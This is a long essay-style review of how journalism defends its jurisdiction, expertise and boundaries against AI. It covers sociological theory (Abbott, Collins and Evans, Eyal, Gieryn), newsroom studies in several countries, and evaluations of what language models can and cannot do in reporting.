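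Suppose a council has awarded a school meals contract without competition. Nobody has complained, and no metric shows demand for an unwritten story, so the reporter has to recognise the problem herself. She notices that the same firm has won two earlier contracts. The firm may be cheap, officials may have been lazy, or a councillor may have friends there, and each explanation would leave different traces in the records. Treatment includes persuading an official to talk, putting the allegation to the firm and deciding what to leave out to protect the source. The article from this investigation may still open with the main fact and quote the council's denial, as a routine report would.

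The investigation also shows a difficulty with the medical comparison, since patients usually know that something hurts, but readers often do not know there is a problem until a journalist tells them. In such cases metrics cannot replace diagnosis, however little contact reporters have with the public. A newsroom that chooses its stories by clicks has switched to the easier task of supplying what readers already want.

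Møller and colleagues propose three remedies. Journalists should *reinforce* their ideals, such as fairness and the public interest, by writing them into rules for AI, learning how the systems work and labelling fully automated stories. Small newsrooms may need help from universities to do this. Educators should *readjust* training, moving from craft routines towards analysis, testing knowledge claims and advanced interviewing. News organisations should *reclaim* time-consuming work by putting the hours that automation saves into investigations and specialist beats.

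Journalists can defend their ideals in words whether or not their daily work changes. New training protects them only while models cannot do the more abstract work it prepares them for, and models can do considerably more of that work now than when Møller and colleagues wrote. Reclaiming investigative work depends on employers, who may prefer to spend the savings from AI elsewhere.

### Who the rival is

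Møller and colleagues treat AI as a competitor in Abbott's sense. Taken literally, this is a mistake, because an occupation that claims jurisdiction asks other people to recognise its exclusive right to a task, and a language model does not. According to *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*, Abbott's scheme treats databases and expert systems as tools that experts use. The competitors might instead be the people who control the technology. In a hypothetical case from Nnona, surgeons lose work to the robotics engineers who control the robots used in a new form of bloodless surgery.

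The engineers in a newsroom are the closest equivalent. They have abstract knowledge that most reporters lack, and whoever designs the system that ranks stories makes some of the decisions that a front-page editor used to make. But journalism is permeable enough to absorb them. An engineer who spends five years building tools for investigations may end up with a byline without objection from any professional body.

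Software vendors want to sell tools to news organisations. They do not need readers to see their staff as reporters, so they can let newspapers make the public claim to the work while the vendors' tools shape how it is done. Platforms and chatbot companies, by contrast, can reach readers directly.

An occupation may lose clients this way without a visible dispute. In 1892 the president of the Law Society, which represents English solicitors, complained that the City of London's commercial disputes had practically left the High Court. Merchants, tired of delay and expense, had set up their own arbitration. Abbott found little evidence that lawyers attacked the arbitrators, and he describes the change as a loss of jurisdiction without obvious conflict. Journalists could lose work just as quietly if readers stop visiting news sites and put their questions to a chatbot.

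Employers can be journalists' rivals even though they pay journalists and publish their work. Abbott's research on lawyers shows that a rival need not be another occupation. He collected complaints about unqualified people doing legal work, in England between 1870 and 1940 and in New York and Pennsylvania between 1910 and 1950. The American lawyers competed chiefly with corporations, and the English lawyers with the state. An organisation can take over a task by having its own staff do it in another way.

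A newspaper company can weaken journalists' control over their work without changing the law or winning over the public. It can tell an editor to approve forty machine drafts a day and leave the next reporting vacancy unfilled. *The two professionalisms of journalism* (Örnebring, 2009) distinguishes occupational professionalism, in which practitioners set the standards for their work, from organisational professionalism, in which managers set them. A manager can praise the "professionalism" of a newsroom that meets its targets while its reporters lose control over what they report.

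Employers are journalists' most plausible rivals for control of work done inside news organisations, with vendors supplying the tools. The companies that run platforms and chatbots are the most plausible rivals for the public's attention. Researchers could test the claim about employers by adapting Abbott's method and collecting union grievances and staff complaints about who may approve, edit or replace AI drafts. Complaints would not help much in testing the claim about public attention, as the example of the London merchants shows.

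### Whether giving up routine work protects journalists

Møller and colleagues want journalists to let routine tasks go and concentrate on specialised work. They see this as another case of division, and they have encouraging examples from accounting and law. Accountants have put up little resistance to software that selects audit samples, and lawyers have accepted the automation of document review, which involves sorting large numbers of documents by their relevance to a case. Both professions now treat these tasks as outside their exclusive jurisdiction and guard the work that needs their judgment.

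Lawyers can bear this more easily than journalists can. The law still reserves much of their remaining work for them, whereas anyone may do investigative reporting. American lawyers also control the firms they work in, because the rule that kept accountants out of joint practices stops non-lawyers from investing in law firms. The partners who automate document review therefore decide what happens to the savings. Most journalists are employees and do not make that decision.

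Professions have also depended on routine work more than the examples suggest. In 1968 a British government board estimated that land and property matters took up about 56 per cent of English solicitors' productive time. Much of that work was transferring houses between owners with fairly standard documents. Solicitors had resisted threats to this work. In 1897 one of them called the state's extension of land registration, which threatened to simplify such transfers, "a public calamity". In New York the Cravath firm specialised in big business but, in its early days, also took on large amounts of routine work because it was organised to do it efficiently. But English country solicitors lost debt collection to banks and small-debts courts, and their profession survived. An occupation can bear the loss of a routine task if it has another dependable source of income, which many newspapers lack.

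The history of accounting shows a risk in moving up to more valuable work. Accounting firms expanded from auditing into consulting, and scandal followed when consulting for audit clients appeared to have compromised the audits. The public relied on accountants mainly for auditing, the duller service. A newspaper might likewise publish excellent investigations but lose readers' confidence because its automated court reports keep getting names wrong.

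Routine work is also how beginners learn. This matters more in journalism than in law because journalists, Anderson observes, almost always define their expertise on the job. A reporter who has sat through two hundred sentencing hearings notices when a sentence is unusually light, and she has met the clerks and solicitors who may later tell her why. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, a study of another profession adopting AI, sets out two views of expertise. If expertise is a substance that people can write down and separate from its setting, a school can teach it without the hearings. If it develops through relationships and shared work, removing the hearings may remove part of the expertise. The examples from law and accounting do not settle which view is right, because they show only that practitioners accepted automation, not how well their juniors learned afterwards.

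Universities might provide the missing experience. Anderson discusses a proposal to turn journalism schools into something like teaching hospitals, where students report real local news supervised by experienced journalists. He worries that this would replace paid staff with students who work for nothing or pay to do it. At Northwestern University's Medill school, students were paying $15,040 in tuition for a quarter in which they worked as full-time, unpaid interns.

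A newspaper could also keep the training by sending a new reporter to court and having her write her own account, then compare it with a model's draft from the same notes. But it would be paying her for a report it could have had for almost nothing.

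## Expertise: what journalists know and can do

Whether it is worth paying a reporter to attend court depends on what she learns there. She could read the sentencing guidelines at home, but she has to be in the building to find out which clerk is willing to explain an odd adjournment. Expertise, the ability to do or judge something well that outsiders lack, includes both kinds of knowledge. Some sociologists think expertise belongs to people, who acquire it from those who already have it, while others think it belongs to the whole arrangement of people, tools and institutions that gets a task done.

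### Doing the work and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans treat expertise as a real capacity that a person has or lacks regardless of what other people think. The Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) explains their scheme in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, using the example of Welsh sheep farmers who observed Chernobyl fallout on their land. Credentialed scientists long dismissed them, but on this view the farmers had relevant expertise all along.

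Much expertise is tacit, meaning that people pick it up by working and talking with others and cannot fully write it down. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give an example from the early days of a high-voltage laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied the group's practice of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential, but scientists could copy the practice without knowing why it worked, and the explanation appeared in print only later.

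Collins and Evans also distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field and add to it, as a surgeon or a climate modeller can, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk competently with those people about their work without being able to do it. Collins, a sociologist who spent 45 years among physicists working on the detection of gravitational waves, noticed the difference in himself. His deepest immersion in their community began in the mid-1990s, and by 2000 he was arguing with the director of their LIGO project about whether tests on a 40-metre prototype justified building machines a hundred times longer. He did not know enough mathematics to do the physics. The post *faking versus making*, on the blog Back of Mind, recounts a test he took later. He and a physicist answered the same questions without looking anything up, and most of the physicists who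 compared their answers could not tell which were his.

This rests on a claim about language that Collins and Evans (2015) set out in *Expertise Revisited I*. A community needs both its practices and its talk, but an individual can come to understand the practices through talk alone. In its strongest form, the claim is that someone who has only talked could in principle match a practitioner in any test that uses only language. Collins and Evans did not really believe this. In 2007 they ran tests with blind people to find where the claim broke down, and were surprised to find no limit. They concede that the claim is hard to prove or disprove, and add that such talk would deteriorate or become distorted without regular contact with practitioners.

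Critics doubt that the category is precise enough. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, object that it puts journalists, activists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level of knowledge. A reviewer in American Scientist thought that the scheme made sense when a single specialty plainly covers a problem, but less so when several specialties and mediators compete. This is a difficulty for journalists because a story such as a chemical leak involves engineers, doctors, lawyers and regulators, and a reporter who can talk competently with the engineers may not be able to follow a toxicologist.

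### Expertise as a network

Gil Eyal, a sociologist at Columbia University, pays more attention to tasks. According to *Gil Eyal*, a profile by Incite at Columbia University, he asks what has to be in place for someone to perform a task expertly, as well as who counts as an expert. On this view, expertise is a network of people, tools, concepts and institutions. To report the chemical leak, a journalist may need an engineer who will talk, a laboratory that can test the river, a law that opens the company's safety records and an editor who will pay for three weeks' work. If the legislature repeals the records law, the newspaper becomes less expert at this kind of story, even though its staff know as much as before.

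Eyal also uses the network to explain why people lose trust in experts who know their jobs. *The Crisis of Expertise*, a summary of his book from Incite at Columbia University, describes a public that relies on experts more than ever while growing more sceptical of them. Eyal argues that the reliance and the scepticism feed each other. Governments call in scientists to settle political disputes, which draws the scientists into the disputes. Opponents find their own experts, scientists appear to take sides, and officials seek more expertise to restore confidence. Journalists contribute to this cycle whenever they set one expert against another. Teaching reporters more about a subject such as chemistry would not cure this kind of distrust, because it does not come from a lack of subject knowledge.

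### Between sources and audiences

The Israeli media scholar Zvi Reich applied Collins and Evans's scheme to journalists. He argues that they are interactional experts who specialise in dealing with sources who know more than they do and audiences who know less, and in managing the exchange between the two. Reich calls this *bipolar interactional expertise* and considers it part of everyday reporting. A court reporter, for example, has to follow a barrister's argument about hearsay well enough to ask a useful question, and then explain the ruling to someone who has never been inside a court.

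In *What on Earth do Journalists Know?*, Reich and Lahav (2020) compare a model of journalists' expertise with the views of 14 editors-in-chief in Israel. The editors wanted reporters to know a field from the inside while keeping an outsider's distance. One warned that a beat reporter who becomes too professional talks "in the language of his small world" and cannot get the story across to readers. These interviews show what employers value in reporters, but not how many reporters have it.

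Some journalists do not know who the experts are on the subjects they cover. Time describes Tammy Boyce's 2006 study of how British journalists covered the MMR vaccine after the researcher Andrew Wakefield suggested that it could cause autism. Under a third of the sources in the coverage met Boyce's definition of an expert. When she asked reporters who had followed the story over time which experts they could have interviewed, they could not name any researcher other than Wakefield.

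The German science journalist Kai Kupferschmidt told Time that he talks to specialists until he stops hearing anything new. When the first new variants of the coronavirus appeared, he briefly felt that he held more pieces of the puzzle than any of the researchers he was interviewing. Few reporters could pass Collins's test with the physicists, but Collins thinks that a journalist who puts time into such conversations can get "90% there with 10% of the effort".

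Reich has become less hopeful and now thinks that the usual ways of choosing between experts without sharing their knowledge work only "arbitrarily", and that specialisation is making the problem worse. He wants journalists to follow the example of good general practitioners, who know when to refer a patient to a specialist. Journalists would keep a "shadow board" of specialists to consult before deciding whether they have a story.

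### Fluent talk learned from text

Interactional expertise used to take years of conversation to acquire. After training on text, a language model can talk competently about subjects in nearly every field, including hearsay, toxicology and gravitational waves. Surgeons can still operate even if a machine can talk fluently about surgery, but most journalists have no comparable skill in the subjects they cover. They also have little of the abstract knowledge that, in Abbott's theory, protects an occupation. Collins and Evans's theory even seems to support the idea that a model could have interactional expertise, since it holds that a person can understand a practice through language alone.

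*Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) argues that learning from the internet is not socialisation, the process by which people absorb a group's ways of judging by living among its members. Children learn the difference between truth and lies in the family. Developers correct a model's behaviour after it has learned from the internet, and Collins thinks this leaves it with no grasp of what truth is. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books, and nothing in the writing would have alerted a reader to the errors. One book had a mistaken title and date, one apparently did not exist, and two were altered versions of other people's books.

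Experts also know things that they have not yet written down. Collins sent a small group of gravitational wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one recipient praised its clear text and figures. The physicists chose not to study it further because they had never heard of the journal or the author, and they recognised the paper as a typical attack on relativity. Physicists learn to make such judgments largely through conversation in small groups, which, as Collins and Thorne point out, do not include language models.

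Collins and Thorne use the same idea to explain why models improve. They start with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door doubles the contestant's chance of winning the car. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still advised switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed the glass doors online, or that developers had put in a correction.

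To test this, Collins and Thorne wrote a new version in April 2025 in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models advised switching to win the car. They also collected 14 human replies and discarded four as unsuitable. The other ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to get cleverer because people keep writing things down, and that models are very good at retrieving what people have written but do not have original thoughts.

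### How the argument stands in late 2026

Some replies to Collins use a different definition of tacit knowledge from his. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Davies's definition concerns the internal structure that causes a system's answers, whereas Collins is interested in what people absorb from a group. A model could have tacit knowledge of grammar in Davies's sense and still lack physicists' knowledge of which journals to ignore.

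*faking versus making* questions how sharp the line is between talking and doing. A laboratory head who has not run an experiment for a decade may understand current research much as Collins did. The post suggests that the distinction matters less in mathematics, where people can reason from known results to new ones, than in fields where authorities disagree and later work overturns accepted findings.

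Events in 2026 showed that models can produce original thought. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, which he found with the company's model, Claude. The conjecture, about the distribution of prime numbers, dated from 1859, and Claude could not have copied a proof because nobody had written one. A month earlier, AFP (October 2026) described in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* how people had used general-purpose models to read historical ciphers that nobody had been able to read before, including an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals.

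Collins and Thorne allow that machines may contribute to fields whose experts agree almost completely on procedure, which may include mathematics. But proving the Riemann hypothesis takes much more than librarianship. Their goat test also has a weakness: they predict that models will solve the puzzle once people have discussed it, so a later success would fit their theory as well as a failure. A fair test now would need current models and unpublished puzzles.

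Their point about access to conversation holds up better and matters most for reporters. News often begins as talk, such as a call from an engineer or a remark on the court steps. A model cannot use that talk until somebody records or repeats it, however well the model reasons. A reporter can give the model her recording, but she has it only because the engineer decided to call her.

### What AI can do in each part of the work

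Models are strongest at *writing*. Time, whose first language is Norwegian, used GPT-4 to improve his English and draft translations of some paragraphs, and another AI tool to help transcribe his interviews. He could hand over this work because he had already found and interviewed people. ChatGPT invented a bibliography for Collins, which shows what can happen when a model supplies the facts as well as the sentences.

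Generative AI models are good at summarising settled knowledge. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, every model answered that they do not, and most mentioned Wakefield's discredited study. The models did better than the reporters in Boyce's research, but their task was easier because, by 2025, large studies had settled the question and health organisations had repeated the answer many times. A model answering in 1998 would have found a new paper by a medical researcher and little written against it. Reporters usually work in that situation, and chatbots still make errors when people ask them about the news.

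In *document analysis*, AI lets reporters search more material than a team could read in time. For a 2023 investigation into Israel's use of 2,000-pound bombs in southern Gaza, *The New York Times* trained a tool to look for large craters in satellite images, and its journalists then checked the results by hand. That tool recognised images rather than generating text, but a language model can similarly search leaked files or court records and propose passages for a person to check. Reporters can discard false matches, but omissions are harder to catch because reporters never see what the software missed.

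The research group Epoch AI provides evidence on analysis and judgment in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Epoch gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work. Two versions of Claude matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a serious fault in an editor.

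These results are relevant to *news judgment*, although Epoch's staff write research, not news. Picking the key finding out of a long analysis is similar to picking the story out of a three-hour council meeting, as a reporter does. The grades also suggest that ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to this ability. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's benchmark index, but when Epoch graded their work by hand, Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable.

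News is often a small departure from a familiar pattern, and Collins and Thorne give an example of a model missing one. Someone told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50 per cent, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors may well answer correctly. A newsroom would do better to test whether they flag a routine contract that has gone to the same firm for the third time.

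*Verification* involves comparing a claim with existing evidence and, when that evidence is not enough, obtaining more. Models that search the web and read long files can do much of the comparing. Obtaining the plant's maintenance log is harder, since somebody has to hand it over. A computer could test every step of the proof that settled the Riemann hypothesis because Alpöge released it in a formal language, but no program can certify that an engineer is telling the truth. Time cites scholars who found that journalists themselves tend to rely on their sources by default, often without any verification if nothing contradicts them, so a newsroom that had a model compare every factual claim with the public record might check more than it does now.

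*Winning sources' confidence* depends on a history between journalist and source. Kupferschmidt says sources are "way more honest" with him because they have dealt with him so often. Another science journalist, Angela Saini, keeps in regular touch with 50 to 60 experts and hears about important papers well before publication. A benchmark that supplies all the documents at the start cannot measure this ability, because no source has to decide whether to share them.

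*Witnessing events* requires presence. A language model can write fluently about an event that nobody has filmed or described, but it cannot report what happened there. A recording may be enough for a council meeting, but probably not for a fire, where the reporter has to decide where to look and whom to approach while things are still happening. Personal experience can matter too. Kupferschmidt, who covers HIV research and is HIV-positive, says he learned from his own diagnosis that there are things a person knows only as a patient.

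### Inability and refusal

A model may be unable to do a reporting task, or people may refuse to let it. Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant will tell a reporter about a faulty valve but would never tell a chatbot, even though the chatbot might ask better technical questions. He trusts the reporter because she can promise to protect his name and will suffer if she breaks that promise, while the company that runs the chatbot may keep a record of what he typed. Stronger legal protection for the conversation might change his mind, but a more capable model would not. Other sources may prefer the chatbot, since some people find it easier to type something shameful than to say it to a stranger.

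Models lack the ability to pick out key findings reliably, so they would produce a worse front page even if readers were happy for software to choose it. A more capable model would help. Given how quickly models improved in 2026, a newspaper would be unwise to base its long-term claim to expertise on this weakness.

Researchers could separate the two obstacles by adapting the test Collins took with the physicists. Editors would compare two lists of the day's main stories, one from a model and one from a colleague, without knowing which was which. Their preferences would measure the model's ability, and any change in those preferences after they learned who had made each list would measure acceptance. A similar test with sources would be hard to run honestly, because it would mean letting the engineer believe he was confiding in a person.

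Eyal's account blurs the separation because it treats a reporter's contacts as part of the network that makes her an expert. If sources refuse to talk to a machine, for whatever reason, the machine lacks part of the ability to report. A newsroom can get around this by sending a reporter to do the interview and giving the transcript to a model, but the source may be less willing to talk to her again if he finds out.

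## Boundary work: how journalists separate their work from AI output

Boundary work is whatever members of an occupation say and do to separate their work from that of outsiders. For example, when a reporter interviews an engineer and a language model writes up the transcript, her newspaper may say that she did the journalism and the software only did the typing. If a website interviews nobody and publishes generated summaries as news, the newspaper's journalists will want to explain why those summaries aren't news.

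### How scientists drew the line

The American sociologist Gieryn (1983) developed the concept of boundary-work in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* to explain how scientists win public standing. He studied how scientists describe science when they want money, jobs or freedom from interference, rather than looking, as philosophers had long done, for a feature that all science shares and nothing else has. In these descriptions, scientists pick out certain characteristics of their work and use them to mark other activities as "non-science".

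One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. Tyndall's science had two rivals, religion and engineering. Clergymen credited public prayer when the young Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, and many people believed that engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs without any help from science. Tyndall stressed useful, observable facts when he compared science with religion, and pure theory when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn did not think this was dishonest, because science is both practical and theoretical, but Tyndall showed the public whichever side helped his case.

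Gieryn's article lists three goals of a profession's boundary work: expanding into other people's territory, monopolising authority and protecting autonomy. In a later book he replaced monopoly with expulsion, and Carlson and Lewis (2015) apply that version to the news in *What are the boundaries of today's journalism*.

- **Expansion** is a claim to work that another occupation does. Doctors, for example, took over childbirth from midwives.
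- **Expulsion** casts out people or practices that claim to belong. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh refused to accept phrenology, the reading of character from the skull, as a science.
- **Protection of autonomy** keeps outsiders from controlling the work, sometimes by blaming them for its bad effects. In 1982, when American officials wanted to restrict scientific publications that might help the Soviet military, a National Academy of Sciences panel replied that the leaks came mostly from other sources, such as equipment sales and espionage.

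Boundary work is how an occupation claims control over an area of work, and jurisdiction is the control it obtains. Carlson and Lewis describe a case in which journalists had both. In 2015 SCOTUSblog, a specialist site on the US Supreme Court, still had no accreditation there. The Court deferred to a panel of journalists who handle Senate credentials, and the panel refused to accredit the site. Journalists have no panel that can stop a website from publishing AI-generated news, so their boundary work against AI has to persuade others, such as readers, employers or legislators.

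### What journalists wrote about ChatGPT

Journalists often write about their own occupation, which gives researchers a record of their boundary work. In *Revisiting the Algorithms Behind the Headlines*, Arjen van Dalen analysed what they wrote about their profession after the launch of ChatGPT, returning to questions from his 2012 study of earlier automated news writing. Journalists now saw a larger threat than they had then. Some defended journalists as a professional group, while others defended the individual writer with a distinctive voice. They denied that algorithms are objective, treated being human as a sign of originality, and insisted that journalists should stay in the loop. In Gieryn's terms, they protected their autonomy but did not try to expand their idea of journalism to include what the new software could do.

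In the 1920s, American journalists set themselves apart from press agents by stressing objectivity and balance. Stressing a distinctive voice would have worked poorly then, since a press agent could have one too. Journalists now stress personality because software can imitate a balanced report. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall similarly changed his account of what made science distinctive when he moved from contrasting it with religion to contrasting it with engineering.

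*ChatGPT, Generative AI, and an Epistemic Opportunity for Journalistic Authority* (Perreault, Lewis and Ely, 2025) draws on 94 English-language pieces from the four months after ChatGPT's launch, 62 from the popular press and 32 from trade publications and organisations that support journalists. Students also interviewed 21 American journalists for the study in late 2023. Perreault went back to the interviewees in March 2025, and 11 replied.

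The journalists in this material tended to divide news into "low journalism", such as weather forecasts and reports of property sales, which software might produce, and "high journalism", the original and creative work that only people could produce. Some admitted that ChatGPT could imitate poor journalism because there was so much of it to imitate. The restaurant critic Jay Rayner asked OpenAI's software for a negative review in his own style and found a line in it that he could have written. Another columnist thought that readers might accept a generated column as his, "but submitted on a dull day". Both experiments involved personal writing rather than routine reports, and they count against the idea that a writer's voice is safe from imitation.

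Perreault and colleagues conclude that journalists turned a crisis into an "epistemic opportunity", a chance to restate why the public should accept their way of finding things out. Journalists did make that case, but whether they convinced anyone is unknown because the articles and interviews record only what journalists said.

Journalists also wrote about AI differently depending on the audience. They dwelt on its dangers in articles for the general public, but were calmer and sometimes enthusiastic about using it in articles for one another. Perreault and colleagues suggest that the public warnings served journalists' interest in professional survival but also reflected a real commitment to the truth. Both motives are plausible, but the difference between the two sets of articles makes it risky to infer journalists' beliefs, let alone their working habits, from what they publish.

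### What journalists told researchers

For *Journalism Will Always Need Journalists*, Amigo and Porlezza (2025) spoke to 16 people in Swiss news media: 13 journalists, an editor-in-chief and two directors of media groups. Five took part in a focus group in October 2023, and 11 gave interviews in May and June 2024. Most used AI for tedious jobs such as transcription and translation. They thought AI would spread more false information and so make verified reporting more necessary, at a time when the public seemed less willing to pay for it.

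The journalists set themselves apart from the software by talking about going out to meet people, reading body language, understanding humour and telling stories with feeling. One radio journalist suggested that even a mistake live on air could help, because it showed listeners that the presenter was human. Amigo and Porlezza describe this human element as an "insurance policy" for journalists' authority, but they also see a difficulty with it, because Western journalists have usually claimed to be impartial and detached, and have kept their emotions out of sight.

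A media group director compared an article written by a person with one written by a machine. The director described the human article as full of emphasis and "very inaccurate" and the machine's as dry but "very precise", yet much preferred the human one. The machine's article would have better served a reader who wanted to know what had happened.

The Dutch interviews by Dodds and colleagues produced the most hopeful account. An editor-in-chief told them to expect "a controlled change" rather than an enormous upheaval. They adopted the phrase for their main idea, that journalists are setting the terms on which AI enters the newsroom, and they identify three ways journalists do this.

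One way journalists separate their work from AI output is to write *adaptive guidelines*. An editor described bringing data scientists from the digital department onto the news floor to help staff work out how to use AI responsibly. They produced a "living document", which the editor expected to revise as opinions changed. Another way is to *experiment*. Staff in one newsroom sent their IT department a wish list of things AI might do for them and arranged to write prompts together one evening. Journalists also *assess the software critically*. A technology journalist objected to having a model summarise a 30-page report because he was paid to read and think about documents.

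Another journalist in the study was already giving a model links and asking for a quick recap of the night's events in Ukraine. That may have been sensible, but it handed over some of the reading that the technology journalist wanted to keep. In the version of the article published in 2026, Dodds and colleagues call controlled change an "interpretative frame". That description is fair, because controlled change is an interpretation of what 13 people said, and nobody has measured how much control they had.

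### Guidelines as claims to authority

Newsrooms use AI guidelines to tell staff what they may do. A newsroom that publishes its guidelines also tells readers, regulators and competitors that journalists are in charge.

Becker, Simon and Crum compared AI policies at 52 news organisations, and Cools and Diakopoulos also examined newsroom guidelines. According to Amigo and Porlezza, both studies found that the guidelines emphasise human supervision, openness about AI-generated content, and responsibility for accuracy and fairness. Such guidelines generally give nobody the power to enforce them. Perreault and colleagues add that many of the 52 organisations had struggled to develop a coherent AI strategy, so agreement on principles did not mean that managers knew how they wanted to use the software.

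Editors may have written similar rules because they share an ethic or because they read one another's policies first. Either way, the policies are good evidence of what news organisations want to claim. A rule that a person must review every text also defines what counts as journalism, since an article drafted by a model can qualify only if an editor has reviewed it. This is expulsion in Gieryn's sense, and it lets a newsroom use the same software as the websites it looks down on.

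Guidelines can protect autonomy too. Amigo and Porlezza warn of "ethicswashing", in which an organisation uses ethical language to win trust without doing much about the risks. They suggest that news organisations could use it to head off regulation as the European Union and national governments pay more attention to AI. The same newsroom can also have practical reasons for writing guidelines. One Swiss public broadcaster wrote its rules partly because it feared that staff would rush off in all directions like a "headless chicken".

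Only one of the organisations that the Swiss interviewees worked for had issued AI guidelines, so most interviewees had no rules to follow. The Swiss Press Council published guidelines in March 2024, but none of the interviewees mentioned them, and when the researchers brought them up, interviewees mostly found them too general. Several wanted journalists to help write the rules, which suggests that they saw guidelines as a way to gain a say as well as to reassure the public.

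### Testing the claims

Journalists in these studies repeated a few claims, most often that *AI is only a tool*. This is a fair description of the software, but journalists usually also conclude from it that AI is no threat to them. Perreault and colleagues state the assumption behind that conclusion, which is that a tool needs someone who knows how to use it, "presumably journalists". But press officers can also learn to use AI, as can publishers who want to employ fewer journalists.

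One writer in the sample compared chatbots to photography. He argued that portrait painters survived the camera because the best of them moved on to impressionism and cubism, though this comparison is less reassuring for the other painters.

The word "tool" also covers very different things. Perreault and colleagues noticed that journalists often spoke of transcription programs and chatbots as if they were the same. *Chatbots as artificial intermediaries* (2026) divides journalists' knowledge work into generating, verifying, selecting and distributing. A transcription program leaves the selecting to the reporter, who can also check any sentence against the recording, while a program that summarises a meeting does some of the selecting itself.

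Jennifer Jolly, a columnist for *USA Today*, had ChatGPT write a sentence about its own ethics in her style. It produced one about how to use "this powerful tool" responsibly, and Jolly agreed with it. Perreault and colleagues include this among journalists' statements that AI is a tool, although ChatGPT supplied the wording.

Journalists also claim that *humans verify*. If the reason is that software makes mistakes, the claim will weaken as the software improves. Some interviewees gave a stronger reason, that somebody has to answer for the result. A Swiss newspaper journalist said that any error in an AI-assisted article would be "my mistake". That responsibility would remain even if the software improved, but a journalist can accept it without checking the draft.

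Checking also takes time that AI was supposed to save. Swiss interviewees found that for some tasks, such as writing news flashes, verifying and editing the output took longer than writing without AI had. A newsroom that checks everything therefore has little reason to use AI for such tasks, which gives newsrooms that have already decided to use it to cut costs a reason to check less.

The claim that *journalism needs judgment* can mean that software is bad at deciding what matters, or that people should decide it even if software could. Tests can settle the first claim, and Epoch AI's results on picking out key findings give journalists some support for now. The second needs an argument about values, and a reasonable one is that citizens can question an editor about her choices and hear her defend them. Calling judgment human is not enough, but journalists easily skip the argument. Van Dalen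 found that they used humanness as a shortcut for originality, even though plenty of human news writing was unoriginal long before ChatGPT.

The division between high and low journalism is also weak because journalists tend to call work low when it is easy to automate. If every task is reclassified as low once software can do it, the claim that AI cannot do high journalism will remain true whatever AI learns to do. Journalists could make the claim testable by naming in advance the tasks they think AI cannot do. An editor might predict that her court reporters will spot unusual sentencing decisions that a model misses, then compare the reporters' work with the model's over six months.

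### How much control journalists have

The Swiss journalists were less hopeful than the Dutch interviewees. They doubted that AI would give them more time for investigations, because management would decide how to use the time saved, with profit in mind. One expected only more tasks, in a system where "productivity is almost a religion". The difference may be partly because the Dutch interviewees included strategy directors and innovation managers, whose jobs may have involved bringing AI into the newsroom. They know a lot about the subject, but they also have a reason to describe the process as under control.

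Samples of 13, 16 or 21 people can show the range of arguments that journalists use, but not how common each one is. The American interviewees were also a select group, because the researchers favoured journalists who knew new technology, and only 13 per cent of the 160 they approached took part. Student interviewers asked them broad questions about adapting to technology and were not meant to press them on ChatGPT. In *A Little of that Human Touch*, Møller, van Dalen and Skovsgaard (2025) studied regular journalists in Denmark, a group whose attitudes researchers had largely neglected. These journalists also acknowledged AI's potential and redefined their own expertise around the human touch, so the claim is not confined to managers and enthusiasts.

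Journalists outside the West also separate their work from AI output. *The Great Wall of the Press* (Kuai and Karlsson, 2026) draws on 2024 interviews with 19 Chinese journalists, most of them at state-run news organisations. These journalists also gave AI routine jobs such as transcription and kept in-depth reporting and news judgment for people. A manager at a national news agency's local branch asked who would be responsible for a report that AI had produced, since "AI cannot take the blame". In an earlier paper, *The Great Journalistic Wall in China*, Kuai (2026) calls such behaviour "preemptive boundary work", which includes insisting that humans must be the final gatekeepers. Journalists under close political supervision draw much the same line as their Dutch and Swiss colleagues, which suggests that the line comes more from the occupation than from Western ideas of a free press.

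Some of the Chinese evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that journalists are in control. A national television editor described an AI system that has screened videos for politically sensitive people since about 2022. She remembered the date because disgraced officials had accidentally appeared beside senior leaders in one of her videos, and she had to write a self-criticism. Journalists usually claim that they check AI output, but in this newsroom software checks the journalists' work. Kuai and Karlsson therefore argue that the study of boundary work should include *structural* boundaries, which organisations build into their systems, as well as the division of *tasks* and the *discursive* work of justifying it.

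They also found that the visible difference between human and machine work can be added deliberately. A journalist at a municipal newspaper, who had tried generating text once, briefly, thought the "machine trace" was obvious. But a provincial television manager said digital presenters had become so lifelike that he had to tell supervisors they were not real people. Nobody was impressed by a digital presenter who looked like the human ones they saw every day, so producers began making the digital ones less realistic. Journalists cannot count on audiences to notice the machine trace if staff have to put it back in.

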